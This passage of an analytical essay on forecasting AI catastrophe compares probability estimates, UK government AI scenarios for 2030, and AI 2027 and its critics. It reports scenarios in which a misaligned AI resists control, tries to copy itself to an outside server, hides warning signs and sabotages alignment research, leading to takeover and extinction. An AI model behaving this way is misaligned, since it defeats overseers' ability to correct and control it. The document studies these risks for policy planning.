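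The possibility that an argument is wrong is also a problem for people who are almost certain of disaster. If an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but there is a 20% chance that it is wrong and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is about 81%. For a middling estimate like Carlsmith's 5%, the correction could raise or lower the figure. If there is a 40% chance that his argument is badly wrong, the estimate falls to 3% if the risk in that case is zero, and rises to 11% if it is 20%.

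Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for errors in their own models. But no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so they say the corrected number will always be a guess. They are right, so the formula is more useful for showing that an extreme number is unjustified than for finding the right one.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts the burden on the other side, arguing in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. He notes that serious accidents happen on about one in 10 million commercial flights, and suggests this as a very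 rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He says decision-makers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

By this reasoning, someone could demand almost any sacrifice by describing a big enough disaster. Price considers this a reasonable worry but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. But these are the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor consider baseless. Ord and colleagues have a better answer. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. By contrast, researchers have described specific ways that building AI could end in disaster, though they would still have to show that a proposed restriction would reduce the danger.

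The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Price is asking when we should take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking when the state may restrict people's freedom. A disputed 1% probability of catastrophe could justify paying for research even if it couldn't justify a ban.

The fourth premise is a moral claim that people can reasonably reject. A ban forces developers to live with other people's beliefs about the danger, but without one, everybody else has to live with the developers' beliefs. Anyone who thinks protection from other people's risks matters as much as freedom from interference will want a decision not to ban to meet the same standard of justification as a ban.

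Critics of this argument also say that uncertainty undermines confident reassurance as well as alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but this is also a claim about the size and direction of the risk, and no track record supports it either. Hardly anyone would advise governments to ignore news that aliens would arrive in 20 years, even though there would be no similar cases to count and no theory of what the aliens would do.

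### Using the numbers for less

Some people want to keep the probabilities but rely on them less. One way is to give a range, such as 0.1% to 10%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, which represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

A range is sometimes enough to settle a decision. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk, which means removing 0.05 percentage points at the bottom of the range and 5 at the top. If removing 0.01 points would justify the measure's cost, the measure is worthwhile across the whole range. If it must remove a full point to justify its cost, it is worthwhile at the top but not at the bottom. People then need another rule, such as preparing for the highest risk in the range, and they may disagree about the rule as much as they did about the number. The ends of the range are also judgements, and a range wide enough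 to be certainly correct, 0% to 100%, would be useless for making the decision.

Another approach is to use probabilities only for ranking dangers. If a forecaster's estimates are all ten times too high, the ranking will still be correct. But the ranking will be misleading if the forecaster exaggerates new dangers more than familiar ones, which is plausible for AI.

Numbers can also show where people disagree, or where one person's beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid. If they give such an attack a 1% chance, their beliefs are inconsistent, because that scenario alone implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times their overall estimate. They probably wouldn't have noticed this if they had only called the risk "very low".

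A government can't tell from any of these uses whether a policy would work. For that it needs two probabilities of catastrophe, one with the policy and one without. A forecast of 10% usually includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger, and a government can't learn from it whether a licensing law would lower the risk to 8% or raise it to 11%.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead

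Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, which would give institutions time to respond.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It either was or wasn't on course to hit us, and further measurements settled the question. The paper contrasts this with the risk of nuclear war, which it says depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet. This distinction is useful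 for deciding what to study. But if a decision can't wait for the research, a 2% chance of catastrophe matters just as much whether it comes from ignorance or from luck.

Their proposals are meant to help whether or not AI turns out to be extremely dangerous. They want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research, requiring companies to report serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They also want more resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. For instance, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which would help against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and a defence that relies on secrecy can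 fail with a single leak.

One group of their proposals doesn't fit this description. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that releasing open models would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously anyway. That makes sense only if they think uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, so they are relying on an unstated rough probability.

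*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. It concedes that AI-enabled cyberattacks put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But it argues that resilience matters more, because open models will probably catch up within months.

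In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander replies to the original essay for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The reply disputes six of the essay's claims, including the idea that governments can give speculative risks a lower priority. Much of the disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution, citing hospitals, where a tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. Alexander replies that doctors didn't wait for their hospitals, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He expects the boldest users to set the pace, especially AI companies that use their own systems to build better ones.

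In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander mostly does not address their argument. They think that even an AI system able to improve itself would face obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the time organisations take to change. The *AI 2027* team has also asked them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, but they think writing such scenarios makes sense only for people who already share that team's view of AI. Without a scenario, their view is harder to test, though they are helping to develop measures that could show which side is right.

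Other critics accept parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) agrees that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It suggests that their policies may be right for the opposite reason, since strong defences are more important when a technology is dangerous. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

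*Radical Optionality* takes a middle position that doesn't depend on a precise probability. It sees a "real possibility" that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and argues that governments should start building the expertise to manage such a change now because doing so would take years. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government. But a government still has to decide whether to hire 50 specialists or 5,000, and that decision depends partly on how likely it thinks the change is.

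## The British government's AI scenarios for 2030: planning without probabilities

Governments have to make decisions about AI before forecasters agree on how dangerous it is. British officials have tried to plan for advanced AI without giving a probability to any of the futures they might face. The Government Office for Science, which gives the government scientific advice, described five of these futures in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) and published a revised set of five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It wants departments to test their policies against the scenarios and see where each policy would fail.

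### From 32 combinations to five

The Office wrote the first set quickly, to feed into the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Its staff consulted more than 70 experts and began by choosing five critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose values nobody knows:

- how capable AI systems will be
- who will own them and who will have access to them
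- how safe they will be
- how much people and businesses will use them
- how far countries will cooperate

For each of the five factors, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations.

The Office used morphological analysis to remove the combinations that make no sense from the 32. This method lists every combination and removes the inconsistent ones, usually by comparing outcomes two at a time. For example, analysts might decide that AI systems that hardly improve could not spread into every part of the economy by 2030. This would rule out every combination that pairs those two outcomes. The other three factors could each still go either way, so the rule would remove 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the analysts also decided that such weak systems could not be extremely dangerous, they would rule out another 8, but 4 of those were already removed,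 so 20 would remain. These two rules are invented, but the Office's own checks cut the list to 13 in a similar way. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the staff wrote a narrative for each.

Because the experts were choosing for variety, a likely future could lose the vote if it resembled another on the list. The Government Office for Science also left out all largely favourable futures, so all five scenarios contain serious problems. It wanted to use the scenarios to test new policies, so it assumed that the British government would introduce none, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action.

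### The 2026 revision

The first set of scenarios soon became dated. In METR's tests, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. When the Government Office for Science revised the scenarios in June 2026, it made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers. It also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, but it doesn't say how many it considered.

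| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the Office considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems much better than those of 2026. The scores are rough. Slow Burn gets a 3 for distribution in the main text, for example, but a 2 in an annex.

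Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, many organisations limit what AI systems may do, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, progress slows just as much, but models that anyone can download become almost as good as the best private ones. Businesses gain cheap, useful tools, while criminals and hostile states use the same models for frequent cyberattacks.

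The next two scenarios also share a capability score. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most of the work and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms replace their staff with AI, two American companies dominate the market, and unemployment in Britain reaches recession levels. A department that planned only around AI's capabilities would miss these differences.

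The Office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It built Take-Off by merging two scenarios from the first set. One of them, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", had scored 4 for safety, and the main worry in it was that nobody could evaluate a very general system across all its uses. Take-Off scores 1 because its leading system is definitely misaligned.

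### Take-Off

In this scenario, companies automate AI research, so each generation of systems helps to build the next. From 2029 the best systems outperform human experts at almost every cognitive task. The leading American companies control the most advanced systems in partnership with their government. Britain and other close allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. Each side treats safety as secondary because it fears that falling even slightly behind could leave it defenceless against cyberattack.

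During training, the leading system has acquired goals nobody intended, including resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks like an isolated fault, and each repair seems to work. The AI now controls critical systems, and its reasoning has become too opaque to check. People still formally approve important decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand. The economy is growing as fast as it did in the boom after the Second World War, but unemployment is higher than in a recession, and only half the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

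The main narrative ends in 2030, before any catastrophe. In a short outlook to 2040, the Office adds that AI systems could use cyberattacks or dangerous scientific knowledge to keep or gain power, and that in the most extreme case this could threaten human existence. Up to 2030, the scenario resembles the middle of Christiano's second story, before the breakdowns start. The narrative is more useful for planning than a detailed account of the catastrophe would be, because it covers years when a government might still be able to act.

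Officials would find it difficult to tell that they were in this scenario, though. The Government Office for Science advises planners to ask how they would know which future they were heading towards. They could look at statistics for job losses or trade restrictions, but security is harder to judge. Take-Off differs from Augmented Growth, which has the best security score of the five scenarios, mainly in what the system is hiding. Officials would see much the same pattern in both, with worrying incidents followed by repairs that appeared to work, because dangerous incidents in Augmented Growth lead to real progress on safety.

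The set also has no scenario in which AI takes off and stays under control. A workshop that Canada's government co-hosted in March 2025 did consider this. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the workshop's five scenarios, three of which include AI far more capable than humans. In one, several actors have such systems under control, and the danger is a very fast war between them. In another, a single actor controls such a system, and the danger is worldwide tyranny. The systems escape human control only in the third, "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A British official who used only the Office's set could easily assume that keeping advanced AI under control would remove the worst dangers.

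### Why the Office gives no likelihoods

The Government Office for Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its work. Its reason for using scenarios also explains this decision, since it says policymakers face deep uncertainty about AI that they can't resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities.

Probabilities would also fit these scenarios badly because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The Office expects the real future to combine parts of several or to move from one to another. The probabilities would therefore not have to add up to 100%, and in 2030 people could argue about which scenario had happened.

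The other reason is that every scenario leaves out new British policy. In the first set, the Government Office for Science called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, so none of the scenarios is likely to come true exactly as written. An official judging a policy would again need the probability of Take-Off both with and without the policy.

Even so, the Office relies on judgements about likelihood. It rejected some combinations as implausible and based the ends of its scales on what it thought could happen. It states as a finding that AI capabilities will keep increasing, and expects a few companies to keep dominating the market for the most advanced systems. It also tells planners to ask whether a proposal would make certain scenarios more likely, which requires at least a rough idea of what makes each one likely.

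The Department of Health and Social Care made a much bigger judgement when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question for health care is how Britain uses and benefits from advanced AI, not whether advanced AI will exist. That may be sensible, but a plan that relied on AI to make up for a shortage of doctors could fail in Slow Burn, and testing it against the three scenarios the department kept would not reveal the problem. Leaving a scenario out of the test has the same effect on the plan as giving that scenario a probability of zero.

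### How many futures a planner can handle

A two-by-two grid, like the one Wack's team tried for France, gives four scenarios. Convergence Analysis gets nine by crossing three possible arrival times for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe. With only these two uncertainties, a planner can think through each scenario in turn, but Convergence Analysis says this usually becomes impractical at about four to six uncertainties.

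Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield reached this limit when they studied whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI developed. In an earlier article for Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, they argued that experts agree so little about the future of AI that governments need to prepare for a range of scenarios. Their full study had four variables with three values each and one with six, which made 486 combinations. They considered how the law would fare under each variable separately instead of examining every combination.

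The drawback is that variables can affect one another. In an example from Convergence Analysis, someone might generally prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than 5. But if making AI safe turns out to be easy, the same person might prefer the earlier date, because the benefits would come sooner. Considering the arrival date alone would then give the wrong answer.

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses a much larger design. Its 14 uncertainties have 47 possible values in total, which combine to make 15,116,544 scenarios. Reading them all nonstop, at one a minute, would take almost 29 years. However, the 47 values form fewer than 1,100 pairs, so checking pairs is still manageable.

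Kilian and colleagues asked experts for forecasts on each uncertainty, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters in their answers: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". This method can handle far more combinations than a workshop, but it makes the scenarios depend on forecasts. Convergence Analysis warns that the scenarios can be no more accurate than those forecasts.

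The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 uncertainties and kept nine that it thought were important and fairly independent of one another. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster, so there were 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre ruled out an AI arms race between America and China without automated AI research as unrealistic. Ruling out one such pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

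The Centre had a different reason for ruling out any future in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It left this out because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely". Readers who see only the final set might wrongly conclude that the Centre considers such misuse inevitable.

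The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in 2025, presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings. In Plateau, AI progress slows, and in 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, but cheap, modest AI tools spread through daily life and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases an equally good open-weight model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and automated cyberattacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. The two endings let a planner see which event separates the good outcome from the bad one, and in Plateau the bad outcome follows from the training run's success.

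The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided not to. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than about which future was more probable.

| Design | Uncertainties | Combinations | Scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Government Office for Science, first set | 5 | 32 | 5 |
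| Hua and Belfield | 5 | 486 | None: they took each variable separately |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | 5, with two endings each |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | 4 |

The designers ended with four or five scenarios whether they started with 32 combinations or 15 million, because readers can't compare many more. A larger design covers more possibilities, but its designers have to discard far more of them, so their reasons for discarding matter more.

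### When a threshold is enough

Suppose a minister has to choose between light and strict oversight of AI companies. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | Progress continues | Take-off goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Light oversight | 10 | −100 |
| Strict oversight | 6 | −10 |

Strict oversight costs 4 points if progress continues, perhaps because useful products arrive later, but it saves 90 points if take-off goes badly. Let p be the probability of a bad take-off, and assume for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities. The two policies are equally good on average when:

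10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 6 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

This simplifies to 4 = 94p, so the break-even value of p is about 4.3%. Strict oversight is better on average if p is above that, so the minister doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 50%.

People sometimes disagree about which side of the line the probability falls on. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, and the line falls between these figures. A bad take-off around 2030 is a different event, but two advisers who gave those figures for it would recommend different policies.

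The advisers might agree on a third option without changing their estimates. Planners who can't agree on probabilities often look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it isn't the best in any of them. Suppose the minister could start with light oversight and tighten it at the first serious warning sign. This might score 9 if progress continues and −25 on average if take-off goes badly, since the warning could come too late. It would then be the best of the three options for any probability of a bad take-off between about 1.3% and 16.7%, so both advisers could support it.

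That strategy could fail in Take-Off, where the system hides the warning signs. The score of −25 assumes about a five-in-six chance that the warning comes in time. If the chance were only one in two, the flexible policy's average score in a bad take-off would fall to −55. The policy would then be best only if the probability of a bad take-off were between about 2.2% and 6.3%, and the advisers would disagree again.

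The break-even value also depends on the scores, which are judgements too. If strict oversight hardly helped in a bad take-off, and scored −95 instead of −10, the minister should choose it only if the probability were above 44%. If instead both original scores for a bad take-off were ten times worse, at −1,000 and −100, the break-even value would be about 0.4%. People may find it as hard to agree on how well a policy would work as on how likely the danger is.

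Some policies don't need a threshold, because they help in every scenario. The Government Office for Science called such measures "low regret" and listed three: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely, and working more closely with other countries. They are a good place to start, but they don't settle the difficult choices, where a policy that helps in one future does harm in another.

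A minister who refuses to use probabilities still has to choose, and the choice implies something about those probabilities. On these scores, light oversight makes sense only if the chance of a bad take-off is below about 4%. Preparing for the worst case means choosing strict oversight even if that chance is one in a million.

Treating all the scenarios alike doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose light oversight scores 10 and strict oversight scores 6 in each of the Office's first four scenarios, and the bad take-off scores apply to the fifth. A minister who counts wins will choose light oversight, which wins in four of the five scenarios, while one who averages the scores will choose strict oversight, which averages 2.8 against −12 for light. Neither method is neutral, because averaging gives Take-Off a 20% probability and counting wins ignores how bad light oversight's one loss would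 be.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota show how easily such judgements can enter a scenario exercise. The workshop's scenarios were meant to reveal neglected risks, and the report invites readers to consider even those that seem unlikely. Yet it calls a complete stall in AI progress unlikely, and says it would be imprudent not to prepare for superintelligence within five years, given the pace of progress and the views of credible scientists. It also recommends that no one develop superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. This recommendation depends on judging that the danger isn't negligible, since otherwise waiting would sacrifice a great deal for little gain.

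### What happened to the climate scenarios

Climate researchers had the same argument 25 years ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100, a range that depended partly on those scenarios.

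Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are, and that if experts didn't tell them, other people would guess. He also showed that the apparent chance of passing a dangerous temperature depended heavily on which scenarios and climate models someone combined.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Nature* the same year. They said that scientists can estimate probabilities for natural systems from repeated measurements, but that future emissions depend on social and political choices, which nobody can measure in advance. They worried that probabilities from experts would make the uncertainty look smaller than it was.

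Their objection also applies to AI, since the chance of Take-Off depends on what governments and companies decide, partly in response to scenarios like these. But the objection is weaker against conditional probabilities than against a single overall one. A researcher can still ask, for example, how likely high emissions would be if countries kept their current policies.

Schneider was right about how people would use scenarios without likelihoods. A later set included RCP8.5, a pathway with emissions near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy, but many studies and news stories described it as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* that RCP8.5 would generally require coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, which would take more coal than is recoverable by some estimates. The pathway implied nearly 5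 °C of warming by 2100, whereas they thought policies at the time would lead to about 3 °C.

Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to keep studying extreme pathways, which are useful for exploring the worst risks, but to label them as unlikely worst cases and give policymakers some idea of how likely different pathways were. They also warned that exaggerating the likelihood of the worst outcomes could make the problem seem harder to solve than it was.

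The British scenarios could mislead in a similar way. The Government Office for Science says that AI progress slows in its first two scenarios, "continues" in the next two and "takes off" in the last. An official could easily take the middle pair as business as usual and Take-Off as the unlikely extreme, although the Office has said neither. The Office can't apply Hausfather and Peters's remedy and label Take-Off unlikely, because experts disagree about whether it is. But a department could work out how likely Take-Off would have to be for a particular policy to be worth its cost, and publish that figure with the assumptions behind it.

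## AI 2027: one future told month by month

*AI 2027* follows a single future month by month, unlike the British scenarios, which describe five futures and give no likelihood for any of them. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called this future their best guess. In the story, an American company automates its programming in early 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project published the story in April 2025 with long supporting forecasts, and much of the later argument has been about those forecasts and the year in the title.

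### Writing a single future

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a blog post in 2021 forecasting AI year by year up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got nearly all of it right, and lists a few misses. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. His record is impressive, but it has to be weighed against all the forecasts from 2021 that went badly and are now forgotten.

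Work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024. The team wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the period after that, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. They used extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant pursued the interests of an assigned role. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

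A writer who works like this will make the story too calm by picking the most likely event for each month. Eli Lifland, another co-author, explains why in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the project. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any one month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, but over three years there is about a 67% chance of at least one such event. Lifland thinks the team probably still included too few strange events.

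The team tried to get the main points right (the timing, the misalignment, the government's involvement) and then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For example, they had to choose a particular goal for the AI systems, and Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. So they could call the story their best guess and still be almost certain that events would not follow it.

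### From automated coding to a committee vote

The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025, but by early 2026 they program well enough to make its progress on AI software 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027 they come close to doing all the programming. China steals the weights of the leading model, the numbers that make up a trained model, cutting its lag to a few months.

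From there the story depends on the same feedback loop as the British Take-Off scenario, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. OpenBrain goes from automated programming to automated research of every kind and then to superintelligence in about a year. Meanwhile its systems gradually acquire goals of their own. Employees notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, but the company decides to carry on. Someone resigns and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

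The scenario has two endings, depending on this vote. If the committee votes to continue, the misaligned systems design their successors to share their goals, spread through the company and the government, and in 2028 start building robots that build more robots. America and China make a deal to merge their AI systems, without realising that both countries' systems are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and manages to align it within a few months. America and China make a similar deal, but this time the American system is aligned. Even in this ending, a very small group of people may end up with enormous power.

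Lifland and his co-authors thought the race ending more likely than the other, but they were less sure about the extinction in it. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in this position would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources. He says that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Readers of the race ending are unlikely to guess that its writers were so unsure about its last event.

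They added the second ending partly because a single ending would have made them look more confident than they were. They also wanted a version of the second ending in which a short pause was not enough to solve alignment but people succeeded anyway. Nothing they wrote seemed realistic to them, because the geopolitics never allowed enough time. That failure is evidence of how they pictured the race with China, but weaker evidence about the world, since someone who expected the American and Chinese governments to cooperate more readily might have found the ending easy to write.

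### The forecasts beside the story

Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, the goals AI systems might have, and security. The team used the computing figures directly in the story, and chose the AI's goals from a list of hypotheses that became the goals supplement. The takeoff forecast helped the team space the milestones. The timelines forecast was meant to show why 2027 was a plausible year, but it came late and changed little in the story.

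That forecast estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but required them to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. By that standard, AI systems in early 2025 had a "time horizon" of about 15 minutes, meaning they could do tasks that take a person about that long. The forecasters chose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need, then calculated when the trend would reach it, using a computer to repeat the calculation many times with different input values.

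### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, who is a computational physicist, published a long critique of this model. Much of it concerned the choice of growth curve. With an ordinary exponential curve, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, for example every 4.5 months. The team gave about 45% of the probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and *n* doublings take:

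45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The answer never exceeds 45, however large *n* becomes, so on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from two starting points, without the model's other adjustments.

| Horizon at the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
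|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 203 months | 45 months |

An AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be useless. Starting there instead of at 15 minutes delays the result by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only about 16 months on the faster curve. When someone tried this in the team's own simulation, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The measured starting point therefore hardly mattered in the nearly half of the forecast that used the faster curve. The 10% reduction in each doubling time mattered a great deal, because the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months with a 5% reduction and after 30 months with 15%. Yet the original model treated both the 10% and the 15 minutes as exactly known.

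titotal accepted that a curve which eventually breaks down can be a fair approximation for a few years, but wanted strong reasons for choosing this one and found hardly any. METR's data were no help, since there were only 11 points. titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well, and one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story attached, put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never.

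In the critique, titotal also found outright mistakes. The model assumed that AI tools were already speeding up AI research, but when titotal ran it backwards, it gave a speed-up since 2022 far larger than the forecasters themselves believed. A graph that the team had been showing to the public as their prediction had not come from the model.

### What the authors conceded

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. They blamed the backwards result on a bug, and fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. They also paid $500 to a second critic, Peter Johnson. All the corrections together moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

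They kept the curve and came to think it had deserved more weight. Lifland now puts about 90% probability on some form of faster-than-exponential growth. He argues that an AI system better than the best human at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. He also thinks that lengthening a task adds fewer new skills when the task is already long. Someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few extra skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many different things. These arguments are reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but they don't establish when or how sharply. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations.

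Asked whether anyone should rely on such a model, the team replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school does have to act on some belief about when AI will transform the job market, even if they refuse to put a number on it. But that doesn't show that this particular model improves on a guess, and corrections of 27 months are large for a forecast whose original median was only 28 months away.

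The bugs matter less for the story, because its date didn't come from the model. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the project began. He thought that AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, and that a few more rounds of scaling up their training on long tasks might be enough. By the time the model was ready, moving the story to 2028 would have meant rewriting much of it. The team say they would have done so if the model had made 2027 look implausible, so the model served mainly as a check. Readers who thought the date came from the model's charts therefore believed it had support that it didn't have.

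### The likeliest year and the middle year

AI 2027 drew a larger audience than its authors expected. Within weeks, by their count, almost a million people had visited the website, and members of the team had spoken at Harvard and at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it. Lifland said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that many people were entering AI safety because of the story. He was disappointed that so few critics wrote scenarios of their own.

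The year in the title of AI 2027 was roughly the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI. Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected it by then, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. The mode and the median differ when a distribution is skewed, as this invented example shows.

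| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, so that is the median. AI forecasts tend to have this shape because the technology could arrive much later than the most likely year, but not much earlier. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 80% chance that it's the wrong one. The mode also depends on how the years are grouped. In this table, the decade from 2031 has a higher probability than 2027 because it is longer.

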